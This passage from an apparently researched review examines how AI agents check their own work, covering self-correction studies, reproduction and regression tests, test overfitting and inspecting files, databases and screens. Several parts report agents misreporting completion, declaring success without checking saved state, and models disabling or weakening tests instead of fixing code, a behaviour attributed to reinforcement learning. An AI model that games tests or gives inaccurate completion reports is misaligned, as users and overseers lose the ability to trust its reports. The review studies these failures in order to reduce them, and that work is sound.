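The result combines two kinds of pressure. Challenges such as "My teacher told me this answer is wrong" offer false evidence, so a model has some reason to change its answer. That challenge lowered accuracy by about 23 points. A plain "Are you sure?", which offers no evidence either way and is closer to an intrinsic review, lowered accuracy by about 8 points.

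All ten models were more likely to abandon a wrong answer than a right one, so they could distinguish the two to some degree, but not well enough to avoid losing accuracy. GPT-4 abandoned 30.3% of its wrong answers and 10.4% of its right ones, which made it about 2.9 times as likely to abandon a wrong answer. Because its initial accuracy averaged 88.4%, it needed to be 7.6 times as likely to break even. Even if every abandoned wrong answer had become right, the formula predicts a drop in accuracy of about 5.7 points, and the measured drop was 6.4.

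The same problem could affect Greenblatt's question, which he describes asking after false reports, when "no" was the accurate answer. Testing whether the question distinguishes finished from unfinished work would require also asking agents that had completed the task. If those agents also admitted to gaps, such admissions would be much weaker evidence that work was unfinished. A question about the agent's own actions is an exception, because the agent can answer it from its trajectory.

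### When checking is easier than solving

The usual argument for self-review is that checking a solution should be easier than finding one. The difference between how well a model can produce answers and how well it can judge them is often called the generation-verification gap.

Boolean satisfiability, or SAT, has an unusually large gap between the difficulty of finding an answer and the difficulty of checking one. The task is to set a list of variables to true or false so that every clause in a formula, such as "A or not B", holds. With 30 variables, there are more than a billion possible settings, and no known method finds a valid one quickly in every case. Checking a proposed setting takes a single pass through the clauses. If they all hold, the answer is right and there is no reason to change it. If one fails, that clause shows where the problem is, which is the information the models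 lacked in the mistake-finding experiment.

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested review on much newer models than the early studies used. Their tasks included SAT, BBEH (a set of difficult reasoning problems) and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE, a set of expert-level questions). They published the share of all answers that changed from right to wrong and the share that changed from wrong to right. Dividing the first by the share of answers that were initially right gives b, and dividing the second by the share that were initially wrong gives c. All the figures below are percentages.

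| Task and model | Before (a) | Right answers spoiled (b) | Wrong answers fixed (c) | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAT, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 | 0 | 74 | 93.6 |
| SAT, Mistral Large | 34.6 | 6 | 50 | 65.0 |
| BBEH open-ended, DeepSeek V3.1 | 35.3 | 7 | 22 | 47.0 |
| BBEH multiple-choice, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.0 | 38 | 20 | 34.5 |
| BBEH multiple-choice, Gemini 3 Pro | 84.0 | 3 | 25 | 85.1 |
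| HLE multiple-choice, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.0 | 77 | 12 | 13.5 |
| HLE multiple-choice, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.2 | 27 | 16 | 35.4 |

On SAT, review did what its supporters hope for. Claude Haiku 4.5 fixed almost three-quarters of its errors without spoiling a single right answer.

On Humanity's Last Exam, the same model's accuracy also rose slightly after review, though the increase wasn't statistically significant. The review replaced 77% of the model's right answers with wrong ones, but accuracy still rose because 89% of the first answers had been wrong, which left far more answers to fix than to spoil. This looks more like drawing a fresh set of answers than correcting the first set. The result is a good reason to look at b and c separately before concluding from a higher score that a model can judge its own work.

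Stav and colleagues also asked two other language models to rate how easy it is to verify an answer to each type of BBEH problem. Types with higher ratings tended to gain more from review (a rank correlation of 0.65). On problems that were neither easy to verify nor heavy on reasoning, such as recommending a film, review had a negligible benefit or made results worse. In one word game, where no clue is simply right or wrong, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell.

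A model may be unable to check an answer even when checking is easy in principle. In 2024, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati tested GPT-4 on graph colouring, planning problems and the number puzzle Game of 24, where a short program can check a solution. GPT-4's performance dropped sharply when it criticised its own solutions, and rose substantially when a reliable external program judged them. Most of the improvement remained even when a rejected solution only led to another attempt, with no detailed explanation of the error. GPT-4 evidently had trouble carrying out the check itself.

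In other cases, checking an answer is little or no easier than producing it, even in principle. If a question depends on an obscure fact, a model that doesn't know the fact can't check its answer either. Confirming that a large code change breaks nothing can take as much work as writing the change. The billing agent can't work out the company's rule for March by rereading, because neither the code nor the instruction states it.

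A survey of the early research by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), fits these results. It found that self-correction works where reliable external feedback is available, or after fine-tuning on a large amount of data. According to *Cross-Context Review* (2026), the survey found no earlier work in which self-correction succeeded with feedback only from a prompted model, except on tasks exceptionally suited to it. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues also criticised many papers for running experiments that didn't suit the questions they were implicitly trying to answer. For instance, improving a deliberately poor first answer doesn't show that a model can improve its best one.

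### The self-correction blind spot

A model may fail to correct an error in its own text even when it has the knowledge to do so. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tests this by planting the same error in either the user's message or the model's own reply. In one version, the user says that the answer to 1 + 1 is 3. In the other, the model's reply already begins with that answer, and the model continues from there.

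Tsui defines the blind spot as 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's text ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's text). A value of 0 means the model does equally well in both cases, and a value of 1 means it never recovers from the error in its own text. Across 14 open models that don't write out long reasoning before they answer, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. On school maths problems with a planted mistake, these models reached the right answer 88.1% of the time when the mistake was in the user's text and 18.3% when it was in their own.

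Few closed models let outsiders write the start of a reply, so Tsui could test only two. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%. On the trivial questions, it corrected 99.7% of errors in the user's text but only 42.7% of those in its own.

Adding the word "Wait" after the planted error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. On the maths problems, accuracy rose from 18.3% to 79.6%. The word contains no information about the question, so the models must already have had most of the ability they needed. Tsui traces the blind spot to training data, since ordinary example answers almost never include a mistake and its correction. Fine-tuning a small model on about 5,300 examples with corrections also removed most of the blind spot.

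Every item in this test contains an error, so the experiment measures how often the models recover from mistakes, but not how often "Wait" would make them abandon a right answer. As in the experiments that stopped on a correct answer, the experimenter already knows where doubt is justified. An agent doesn't know this, and if it added "Wait" after everything it wrote, it might well lose some correct work, as the FlipFlop models did.

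Planted errors are also easier to recognise than many real ones. Tsui took errors that three small models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the models as the user's text. The models corrected between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. They may have lacked the knowledge to correct the rest, in which case changing the apparent author wouldn't help. Tsui therefore treats the 64.5% as a result of the controlled test, not an estimate of how often models miss their own errors in practice.

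The blind spot is still a plausible reason why an agent could review its own trajectory less effectively than someone else's. *Cross-Context Review* proposes giving the finished work to a fresh session, where it appears as outside material, but does not measure whether this removes the blind spot.

### Reasoning models

Reasoning models, which write a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, had a small blind spot in Tsui's tests. In some cases it was negative, meaning that they recovered more often from errors in their own text. Qwen3-235B, which can run with or without this reasoning, averaged 87.6% with it and 32.8% without it in the planted-error tests. Many reasoning models responded to a planted error by writing "Wait" or "But" without being prompted to.

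So the early finding that models rarely correct themselves mid-answer doesn't hold for reasoning models, which already do some reviewing before they give an answer. That may leave fewer mistakes for a separate review to find. Stav and colleagues suggest this as one reason the Gemini Pro models made only small gains outside SAT.

Another possible reason is that a strong model's remaining errors are harder to repair. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) calls this the "error depth hypothesis". In its data, 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were slips in calculation, compared with 22% of the errors of a stronger DeepSeek model, which more often set the problem up wrongly. GPT-3.5 corrected 68% of its errors over three rounds of review, while DeepSeek corrected 20% in the first round and then stopped improving. If this pattern is general, better models gain less from review, because they have fewer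 wrong answers to fix and fix a smaller share of them.

Models can still improve their accuracy if they spoil very few right answers. On the open-ended BBEH problems, Gemini 3 Pro fixed only about 9% of its wrong answers but spoiled just 0.5% of its right ones, and its accuracy rose from 80.9% to 82.3%. Its fix rate was about 19 times its spoil rate, and it needed a ratio of only 4.2 to break even. GPT-4's ratio in the FlipFlop experiment was less than 3, although the tasks and prompts were too different for a direct comparison.

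A longer review isn't necessarily better. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026), a study of small models with and without special training in reasoning, found that using more words for self-correction was associated with lower accuracy. Harder questions may cause both the extra length and the extra errors, so the result doesn't show that shortening the review would help.

### Which of the older conclusions still hold

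The broad claim that review lowers accuracy is out of date. Stav and colleagues compared first and reviewed answers on the SAT, BBEH and Humanity's Last Exam, in 20 combinations of model and test. Accuracy rose after review in 18 of them, and the increase was statistically significant in 14.

But newer models are only part of the explanation. Stav and colleagues chose tasks where they thought review had a good chance of helping. Most of the first answers were much less accurate than GPT-4's on school maths, so they were easier to improve on. The researchers also didn't compare review with using the extra computation to answer again, the comparison that had weakened earlier claims for debate, so some of the improvement might come from having a second try.

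The older finding about judgment has held up better. A model's review is useful when it can test the answer against something definite, but unreliable when it has only a general impression. The three faults that Huang and colleagues identified in earlier experiments are still worth looking for in any new claim about self-correction.

None of these experiments involved an agent that had edited files or changed records, and Stav and colleagues specifically exclude writing code. The closest practical lesson is probably that an agent should be selective about revising finished work. It has good grounds for a change if it finds that a line of code contradicts a stated requirement, but if it has only a vague sense that something might be wrong, it would do better to run a test before changing the code.

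## Running tests before reporting

What a passing test can tell an agent depends on what kind of test it is and where its expected result came from.

### Regression tests, reproduction tests and the agent's own tests

Most projects already have tests, which developers call regression tests when they use them to check that a change hasn't broken something that used to work. The billing program might have one that checks that a customer who joined on 15 May has a payment due on 15 June. These tests can reveal new faults, but they rarely cover the reported one, because a test that covered it would already have been failing.

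A reproduction test triggers the fault that the user reported. For the billing bug, the test would compute the date of the charge after 31 January and check that it is the last day of February. The agent bases the expected date on its understanding of the user's complaint.

The agent can also write tests for the solution it has chosen. For example, if it adds a helper function, last_valid_day, that turns a nonexistent date into the last day of the month, it might test that 31 April becomes 30 April. Such a test catches mistakes in the new code, but its expected result, like 28 March in the earlier test, is based on the agent's own assumption about the right answer.

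### The fail-then-pass procedure

A reproduction test is most useful if the agent runs it both before and after the fix. In the billing job, the agent writes a test that expects a charge on 28 February 2026 for a customer who joined on 31 January. Before the agent changes the date function, the test fails with a message such as "expected 28 February, got 3 March", which is the fault the developer described. The agent then changes the function and reruns the test, which now passes. Finally, it runs the regression tests to see whether the change broke anything else.

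The first run shows that the test distinguishes the broken program from a working one. A test that checked only whether the next charge falls after 31 January would have passed both times, because 3 March is also after that date.

Researchers grade reproduction tests in much the same way, but they use the project developers' fix for the second run. In one benchmark, TDD-Bench Verified, a test must fail on the old code, pass on the developers' new code, and cover the changed lines well (*Otter*, 2025). *Heterogeneous Prompting and Execution Feedback for SWE Issue Test Generation and Selection* (2025) reports that, for 63.0% of the benchmark's tasks, the test generator e-Otter++ with Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced a test that failed on the old code and passed on the new code. An agent at work doesn't have the developers' fix, so it has to use its own fix for the second run.

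### Failing for the wrong reason

Suppose the billing agent writes a test for last_valid_day before writing the function. The test fails because the function doesn't exist yet, then passes once the agent writes it. But if the agent forgets to call last_valid_day from the code that schedules charges, the customer still pays on 3 March. The test doesn't catch this because it never runs the scheduling code.

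The agent could have noticed this from the first error message, which would have been about a missing function, not a charge on 3 March. *Issue2Test* (2025) describes a test generator that checks for this kind of mismatch and keeps revising a test until it fails in a way that matches the problem in the bug report.

Tests written to reproduce a bug often fail for unrelated reasons. In *A Taxonomy of Failing Bug Reproduction Tests on SWT-Bench*, Filippelli, Taherkhani and colleagues (2026) examined 994 tests written by two tools, AssertFlip and OpenHands, using two small OpenAI models. They found that 435 were not valid reproductions. The largest group, 120 tests, had errors in the test environment, such as a missing module, and another 101 used a library incorrectly. Only 58 had the wrong expected result, and 19 came from a misunderstanding of the requirements. An agent that checked only whether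 a test failed on its first run could mistake many of the invalid tests for reproductions of the bug.

Most of the environment errors came from the weaker model. GPT-4o-mini with OpenHands had 81 of the 120 errors, over 196 tests, while GPT-5-mini with the same tool had 34 over 464 tests. So newer models probably make this mistake less often.

AssertFlip starts with a test that passes on the broken program. In the billing job, this test would check for 3 March. If it passes, the setup works and the test reaches the faulty code. The tool then flips the assertion (the line with the expected result) so that the test fails because of the bug. With GPT-5-mini, 17.1% of AssertFlip's tests were invalid, compared with 39.2% for OpenHands. But AssertFlip produced far fewer tests and reproduced 45.5% of the issues, while OpenHands reproduced 62.4%.

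There is some evidence that tests rarely fail for the wrong reason if they complete the whole procedure. *Automated Generation of Issue-Reproducing Tests by Combining LLMs and Search-Based Testing* (2025) reports a manual check of 50 tests written by a language model, all of which had failed on the broken code and passed on the fix. All 50 targeted the reported problem. However, the second run used a known fix for the issue. The last_valid_day test would have failed there because the developers' version has no function with that name. *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026) has a category for such tests, which fail on the broken program and pass on the model's own repair but fail on the developers' repair. An agent that can only test its own repair cannot distinguish these tests from good ones by the pass alone.

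### What regression tests miss

A regression test can't find a fault in code that it never runs. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the code changed by agents the projects' existing tests ran, using 213 Java and 1,664 Python pull requests that projects had accepted. The tests ran 61.5% of the changed lines in Java but only 27.0% in Python. In 64.8% of the Python pull requests, they ran none of the changed lines. If an agent had truthfully reported "all existing tests pass" on one of those, the result would have been no evidence that its new code worked.

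The figures come only from projects that the researchers could build and measure, so they may not be typical. They may also overstate how much the tests checked, because a test can run a line without checking its result.

In the 605 Python pull requests where agents changed tests, those changes raised coverage from 24.8% to 34.5% on average. But coverage rose in only 136 of the 605. In about three-quarters of the others, the agent had added new tests, but they ran no changed lines that the project's tests didn't already run. Error-handling code was tested least, and 81.0% of its Python lines were not run by any test. For the billing agent, that might be the code that handles a customer with no sign-up date.

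Tests can miss errors, as an example in *From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement* (2025) shows. A model correctly repaired how a program combined its data, but it also deleted a block of code that ran only if a certain file existed. No test covered the case where the file existed, so the changes passed every test.

Agents also write tests that rely on mocks, such as the mock client in the plugin case. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) warns that agents' heavy use of mocks may make their tests less effective at checking real interactions.

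Running every regression test can take too long on a large project, and running only the nearest ones can miss code elsewhere that depends on the change. *TDAD* (Alonso, Yovine and Braberman, 2026) gave an agent a text file listing the relevant tests for each source file. On 100 tasks with a compressed version of Qwen3-Coder 30B, the agent's patches broke 562 previously passing tests (6.08% of those checked) without the list and 155 (1.82%) with it. When told to write tests first but not given the list, the agent broke 799 (9.94%).

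A few tasks dominate these totals. On one task, the unaided agent broke all 322 tests and the agent with the list broke 12, which accounts for 310 of the 407 fewer failures. With the list, the agent solved two fewer tasks, and a slightly higher share of its patches broke at least one test (33.3%, compared with 30.2%). Under the test-first instruction, three tasks on which every test failed account for 603 of the 799 failures. The experiment gives some support for telling an agent which tests to run, but only weak evidence that test-first instructions do harm.

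### Passing generated tests and failing withheld ones

A patch can pass a reproduction test without properly fixing the bug. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens on the 449 tasks in TDD-Bench Verified. For each task, one system wrote a patch and e-Otter++ wrote a test from the bug report, both using the same language model. The researchers then ran the project developers' tests, which neither system had used as its target, on the patches that passed the generated tests.

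With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 50 of the 229 patches (21.8%) that passed the generated tests failed the withheld ones. With GPT-4o, 58 of 176 (33.0%) failed. Both models are old, so current agents may well do better. Some of the failed patches may also have been acceptable. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites an OpenAI audit of a related benchmark, which found developers' tests that required a particular implementation or behaviour that the bug report didn't mention.

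Ahmed and colleagues next let the model revise the code or the test, for up to 15 rounds, whenever the code failed the test. With Claude, 22 more patches passed the generated tests, but 14 of them failed the withheld tests. Among all patches that passed the generated tests, the share that failed the withheld tests rose to 64 of 251 (25.5%) with Claude and 71 of 198 (35.9%) with GPT-4o. Claude's net gain was only five solved tasks, because one of the eight successful revisions had started from a patch that already passed the developers' reproduction test, and two other tasks went from solved to unsolved.

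One of the bugs was in Django, a framework for building websites. Its admin pages showed stored data in Python's notation, {'foo': 'bar'}, when they should have used JSON, {"foo": "bar"}. The generated test checked only that example. The model's first patch failed the test, so the model rewrote the code to convert the value to JSON and show a blank placeholder if the conversion failed. The new patch passed. But the developers' test also included a value that can't be written as JSON, and required the page to show it in Python's notation instead of a placeholder.

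*Unlocking Model Potentials Through Adaptive Multi-Agent Scaffolding for Efficient Issue Resolution* (Chen, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) points out that the order in which an agent writes its test and patch matters. If the agent writes a narrow test first, it may write a patch that satisfies only that test, and if it starts with the patch, it may write a test to fit it. In one example, a wrong patch changed the form of a database query, and the agent's test checked for the new form without checking whether the query returned the right records. Writing the test first keeps the agent from fitting the test to the patch, though the test can still repeat the agent's misreading of the task.

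Changed lines that an agent's own tests don't run are a warning sign, and the agent can check for them without seeing the developers' tests. In the experiment by Ahmed and colleagues, the generated tests typically ran all the changed lines of patches that proved correct, but less than 80% of the changed lines of patches that failed the withheld tests. The averages were closer, at 95% and 90%, so full coverage is only weak evidence that a patch is correct.

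Even a patch that passes a good reproduction test can break code that worked before. When the researchers gave Claude the developers' reproduction tests, 13 of the 223 patches that passed them still broke regression tests.

### Does writing more tests solve more tasks?

*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studied 5,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from Python projects. The agents used a very simple scaffold that let them run commands and suggested testing edge cases, but otherwise left the testing to them. In the first 3,000 runs, six models each attempted all 500 issues.

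| Model | Runs with a new test file | Tasks solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6% | 74.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.0% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.4% | 71.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.6% | 63.4% |
| MiniMax M2 | 98.6% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 88.4% | 60.0% |

GPT-5.2 almost never wrote a test file, yet it solved nearly as many tasks as Claude Opus 4.5. The three models that most often wrote test files solved the fewest tasks. This comparison can't isolate the effect of testing, because the models differ in many other ways. Agents ran their new tests an average of 6.45 times on tasks they failed to solve and 4.82 times on tasks they solved, perhaps because they kept testing when they were stuck.

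In the other 2,000 runs, which were closer to an experiment, Chen and colleagues changed the instructions for four of the models and compared each run with the same model's original attempt at the same task. They asked two models to write at least one new test file and told the other two not to write any.

| Model | New instruction | Tasks where test writing changed as asked | Solved before | Solved after | 95% confidence interval for the change |
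| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 93.2% | 359 | 359 | −2.8 to +2.8 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 36.8% | 371 | 366 | −3.4 to +1.4 points |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Don't write tests | 68.0% | 317 | 304 | −6.4 to +1.2 points |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Don't write tests | 74.6% | 300 | 291 | −5.8 to +2.2 points |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and the largest was 13 tasks out of 500. The effect on token use was much clearer. Without new test files, Kimi K2 Thinking processed 49.0% fewer input tokens and DeepSeek 32.9% fewer. When asked to add tests, GPT-5.2 wrote 19.8% more output but solved the same number of tasks, gaining 27 and losing 27.

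Chen and colleagues counted only new Python test files, so their results don't show that testing is useless. An agent could run the project's existing tests, or try a short piece of code from the command line, and neither would count. GPT-5.2's 2.4% therefore doesn't measure how often it tested its work. The revised instructions changed whether agents created test files but left them free to check their patches in other ways.

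The confidence intervals are also wide. Kimi's result is compatible with a true loss of 6.4 points, or 32 tasks, which many developers would care about. Each model attempted each task once per set of instructions, and some of the original runs used a different release of the scaffold, so chance and software differences could hide a modest effect in either direction.

In test files from the five models that wrote enough of them to analyse, statements that printed a value outnumbered assertions. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged about 20 such prints and 5 assertions on the tasks it solved. Printing a value can help an agent understand a program, but a file that only prints values will finish without an error even if the values are wrong. The agent therefore has to read the output before calling the result a pass.

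Most importantly for completion reports, the study measured how many tasks were solved, not whether the agent reported its results honestly. If an agent can't fix a bug but a test shows that the bug is still there, the agent has a reason to report failure where it might otherwise have claimed success. Testing could therefore make reports much more accurate without changing the number of solved tasks. GPT-5.2 left 141 tasks unsolved under both sets of instructions, and the totals don't show how often it told the user so.

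### When the test may be wrong

An agent's test can also fail a correct solution. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWEPatchTest*, ran agent-written tests against many solutions to the same issue. Their benchmark has 619 tasks and 82,579 patches, and they labelled each patch correct or incorrect by running the task's official tests.

GPT-5.6 Sol's tests rejected 88.57% of the incorrect patches on average, but accepted only 50.20% of the correct ones. Claude Opus 5's tests rejected 85.91% of the incorrect patches and accepted 66.76% of the correct ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests failed on the broken program and passed on the developers' fix in 59.29% of tasks, but in only 9.21% did they also classify every other patch correctly. The last standard is strict because a task has about 133 patches on average and a single error counts as failure.

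The average rates are more useful for interpreting a test result. Suppose an agent solves 700 of 1,000 tasks correctly and its tests have the same rates as GPT-5.6 Sol's. About 351 of the 700 correct solutions pass, and 349 don't. Of the 300 wrong solutions, 266 fail and at most 34 pass. So at least 91% of the solutions that pass are correct, but so are more than half of those that don't pass. An agent that rewrote its code after every failed test would often rewrite code that worked.

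These numbers are only a rough guide. The patches came from many different agents, but an agent that tests its own patch may make the same mistake in the test and the patch. A pass would then be less reliable than 91%. Lu and colleagues also left out issues that were consistently easy to reproduce, so their tests may have been wrong more often than tests for everyday bugs would be.

In one case, the web server Caddy failed to start when an option called default_bind listed several addresses. GPT-5.6 Sol's test failed before the fix and passed after it. But the test also required an error message when the option was empty, which neither the issue nor the official tests required, so it rejected a correct patch. It also accepted an incorrect patch because it didn't check the order of the addresses, which the official tests did. The issue didn't mention the order, so it's hard to blame the agent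 for leaving out that check.

When a test fails, the agent needs to find out whether the code or the test is wrong before changing either. For a regression test, it can start by running the test on the original code. If the test fails there too, the agent's change didn't cause the failure. If it passes there, the agent should compare the test's expected result with the user's instruction and the project's documentation.

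In the billing job, an earlier developer might have written a test by recording what the program did, so the test requires a charge on 3 March. Wu and colleagues note that assertions copied from a faulty program can preserve the fault. A correct fix will make this test fail, and the agent can justify updating it because the user has said that 3 March is wrong. Suppose a second test fails because it requires a charge on 31 March and the agent's code produces one on 28 March. Nothing the user said contradicts this test, so the agent should suspect its code first. If it dismissed both tests as out of date, it would discard its best evidence that it had misread the rule. If the instruction and the documentation don't establish which date is correct, the agent should leave the test failing and tell the user.

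When a test fails, models seem inclined to change the code rather than the test. When Ahmed and colleagues let Claude 3.7 Sonnet choose what to revise, it changed only the code in 18 of the 22 cases that ended in a pass, and only the test in three. This default is sensible when the project's developers wrote the test, but riskier when the agent wrote it a few minutes earlier.

The opposite habit is to adjust a test until the patch passes. The system built by Chen, Ahmad and colleagues discourages this by letting its test-writing component revise a test only if the test is incomplete or repeated failures suggest that it is invalid. Even then, the component should add stronger checks, not weaken the test to suit a failing patch. The rule would need an exception for a plainly wrong expected value, like the charge on 3 March, which the agent has to correct. The new value should come from the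 user's instruction, because if the agent copies it from the patch's output, the test will pass whatever the patch does.

### When the agent can change the tests

A passing test is evidence that the code works only if the test could have failed. An agent that can edit the tests, or the software that runs them, can remove that possibility. It might delete a test, skip it or weaken it until almost any result passes, and the output could still end with "all tests passed". According to Ahmed and colleagues, Baker and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on coding tasks can lead a model to disable tests instead of improving the code.

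It can also happen without any attempt to cheat. Wu and colleagues describe an older automatic repair experiment on the interpreter for the PHP programming language. The repaired interpreter could be used in judging its own tests, so a faulty repair could affect the verdict.

Forbidding all changes to tests would be impractical, because some tests have to change when the program's intended behaviour does. An edited test is also not in itself a sign of cheating. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) found that pull requests made with agents more often added tests, while those written by people more often modified or deleted existing ones.

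A developer can keep the original tests where the agent can't alter them and also run them on the finished code. In the billing job, the original test that expects 3 March would then fail, and the developer could see that the agent had changed it and judge whether the change was justified. Counting the tests that ran and those the agent skipped would also help, since a run that skips every test may still finish without an error.

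## Inspecting the final state of files, databases and screens

To find out whether the charges already waiting in the database have the right dates, the billing agent has to read the records its work was supposed to change, because its tests can't show this.

### Conditions for the end state

The agent first turns the request into conditions that must hold when the work is finished. After its last action, it rereads the relevant state and compares it with those conditions. It also checks that nothing else has changed.

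*Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (Yin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) splits the conditions for passing a task in its benchmark, BreakingWeb, into the changes the agent must make and the state it must leave alone. If the instruction is to mark five unread invoice emails as read, the first part requires those five updates and the second forbids changes to any other message. An agent fails if it marks only four of the emails, or if it marks all five and an unrelated one.

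Users rarely mention the second part. Someone who asks an agent to fix the dates usually doesn't add that it should leave the other customers' charges alone, so the agent has to add that condition itself.

The agent also needs to record the state before it starts. *Task-State Governance* (2026) proposes a checking system for agents that work through the screen. The system requires visible evidence that the agent made the requested change. Otherwise, an agent could do nothing and claim credit for a state that already existed.

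An agent shouldn't change the state it is inspecting. *VeriCUA* (2026) gives an inspecting model a live browser but forbids it to create, edit, delete, send or buy anything. Even opening an unread email to check it can change the state, because this usually marks the email as read.

### A refund seen in three places

Suppose a customer paid by card for a $60 lamp and a $40 kettle in one order, and the kettle arrived broken. A shop employee tells an agent to refund the kettle. When the agent finishes, there should be exactly one refund of $40, to the same card, and the order should list the kettle as refunded. The lamp should still be paid for, and no other order should have changed. The agent first looks up the order and finds no earlier refund.

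The agent calls the refund tool, which returns "Refund submitted". This is weak evidence that the refund went through, because it shows only that the shop's software accepted the request. The agent might get the same message even if the software then failed to save the refund or the payment company rejected it.

Next, the agent queries the shop's database and finds one new refund of $40 for this order, so the software saved the request. In Advani's airline example, a query like this would have shown that the promised $686 refund didn't exist. But the database row records only what the shop requested. If the payment company rejected the refund, the database might still list it as complete until somebody compared the two systems.

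The strongest evidence is in the payment company's ledger, which lists the money that actually moved. A credit of $40 to the right card shows that the company carried out the refund. The ledger can also reveal a mistake that doesn't appear in the shop's database. If the agent's first call timed out and it tried again, the company might have processed both calls while the database saved only the second. The ledger would then show two refunds, even though the database showed one, as intended.

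Each reading is closer to the actual payment than the last, so there are fewer ways for it to look right when the refund has gone wrong. Even the ledger doesn't show whether the customer's bank has credited the account, or whether the employee meant to refund the whole order. Unlike the telecom customers, who could look at their own phones, this customer can't see the shop's records. If the agent doesn't check those records, probably nobody will until the customer complains.

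Yin and colleagues tested six browser agents in 504 runs where the website returned a successful response but changed nothing on the server. The agents failed 70% of these runs, with failure rates from 62% to 94% depending on the model. The false response can't account for all of these failures, because the same agents failed about 44% of tasks on unmodified websites. But an agent could have detected the false response by reading the state again before it stopped.

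### Old, early and incomplete readings

An agent that reads the state can still reach the wrong conclusion if the reading is stale, for example because the browser shows a saved copy of a page or a file search finds the output of an earlier attempt. *StructAgent* (2026) describes a system that checks both files and screenshots. The file checks found evidence that the screenshots missed, and the screenshots revealed that some file checks had matched old data. In the refund case, the agent can compare the time on the ledger entry with the time of its own request.

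The agent can also check too early. Screens often lag behind clicks, so *VLAA-GUI* (Han, Tu and colleagues, 2026) requires its desktop agent to wait until the screen is stable before it finishes. In the refund case, if the agent checks the ledger after one second, finds nothing and sends the request again, the customer may get the money twice. The agent should wait and check again before repeating anything it can't undo.

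An incomplete reading is harder to notice because everything in it may be correct. In one *StructAgent* task, the agent had to fill in 21 table cells with the host cities of three conferences for every year from 2013 to 2019. It claimed to have finished after filling in eight. A check of the whole table rejected the claim, and the agent continued until it had filled in all 21. A database query that returns only the first 50 rows can cause the same problem. Working out how many records to expect before looking can help the agent notice that some are missing.

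A fresh and complete reading doesn't help if the agent inspects the wrong thing. This fault was common in the failed software installations that *DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studied.

### What a screenshot leaves out

Many agents operate software by looking at the screen and clicking. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026) gives examples of work that looks right in every screenshot but fails the benchmark's test. An agent types the correct formula into a spreadsheet but closes it without saving, or edits a picture but never exports it. According to *GUI vs. CLI* (2026), agents that work through the screen often complete a plausible series of steps and declare success without checking the exported file or the saved state.

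A checker that judges from the screen can pass a failed run or fail a successful one. *VeriCUA* (2026, not the browser inspector of the same name) describes a run in which the user asked for one video and the agent recorded three clips. Two other checking systems passed the run, although the app's media store contained the extra clips. In another run, the agent set up a playback queue in the requested order, but both systems wrongly failed it. The correct order could be confirmed only in the app's database.

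One response is to make the check stricter. *CANDID* (2026) instructs the checking model to assume nothing about hidden state, to demand evidence that a save or deletion took effect, and to risk rejecting finished work rather than accepting unfinished work. If the checking model had only screenshots, it would have to reject the agent's work on the playback queue every time, and the agent might spoil a finished task by continuing. Giving the agent read access to the app's database would solve the problem without causing these false rejections.

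Sumyk and Kosovan (2025), in *Are We Done Yet?*, measured how well models can judge whether a task was completed from only its description and the final screenshot. Five models judged the work of three agents on 1,260 tasks in macOS apps. The judges' accuracy, measured against human labels, ranged from 52% to 73%. These models are old (Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best), and newer ones would probably read the screen better. But if the screenshot doesn't show whether the agent saved a file, no model can tell from it.

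When a judge rejected a result, the agent received the judge's reasons and tried once more. This raised the agents' success rates by an average of 27% in relative terms. Sumyk and Kosovan compared these results with the agents' first attempts, so some of the gain may have come from trying again.

### When a summary replaces the file

A long job can produce more text than a model can read at once. The scaffold then replaces the earlier part of the history with a summary, a process called compaction. An agent that relies on the summary is reading a description of an earlier observation, not inspecting the current state.

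*Compaction as Epistemic Failure* (2026) is a case study of how this can go wrong. On 11 July 2026, its author used Claude Code to run a script that sent a series of queries to an online service and was supposed to save the results in a file. According to the terminal output, the first two queries, A1 and A2, succeeded. A time limit then killed the script, which ended with exit code 143, indicating a forced stop. The summary still recorded A1 and A2 as completed, with specific results.

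A new session using a different version of the model inherited the summary and treated both results as confirmed. A separate chat session did the same when the author mentioned them. The author eventually opened the output file and found only 11 query attempts, all of which had failed with an error. The case study attributes the mistake to treating text that appeared on the terminal as if the script had saved it.

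If the time limit killed the script before it could write its results, it is unclear why the file contained 11 failed attempts or why A1 and A2 had succeeded on the terminal. The file may have come from another run, or the script may have written some results as it went. Either way, the file did not support everything in the summary.

A case study by a single author can show that an error of this kind is possible and how it might pass from one session to the next, but not how often this happens. The author calls the failure reproducible and lists steps to reproduce it, but doesn't report any repeat trials. The study's three other incidents don't help show how often it happens, because none of them involves a faulty summary. In one, the model reported that a database was working when its synchronisation had been failing silently for 20 days. Claude Code's public documentation doesn't describe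 compaction in enough detail to establish whether its design caused the error.

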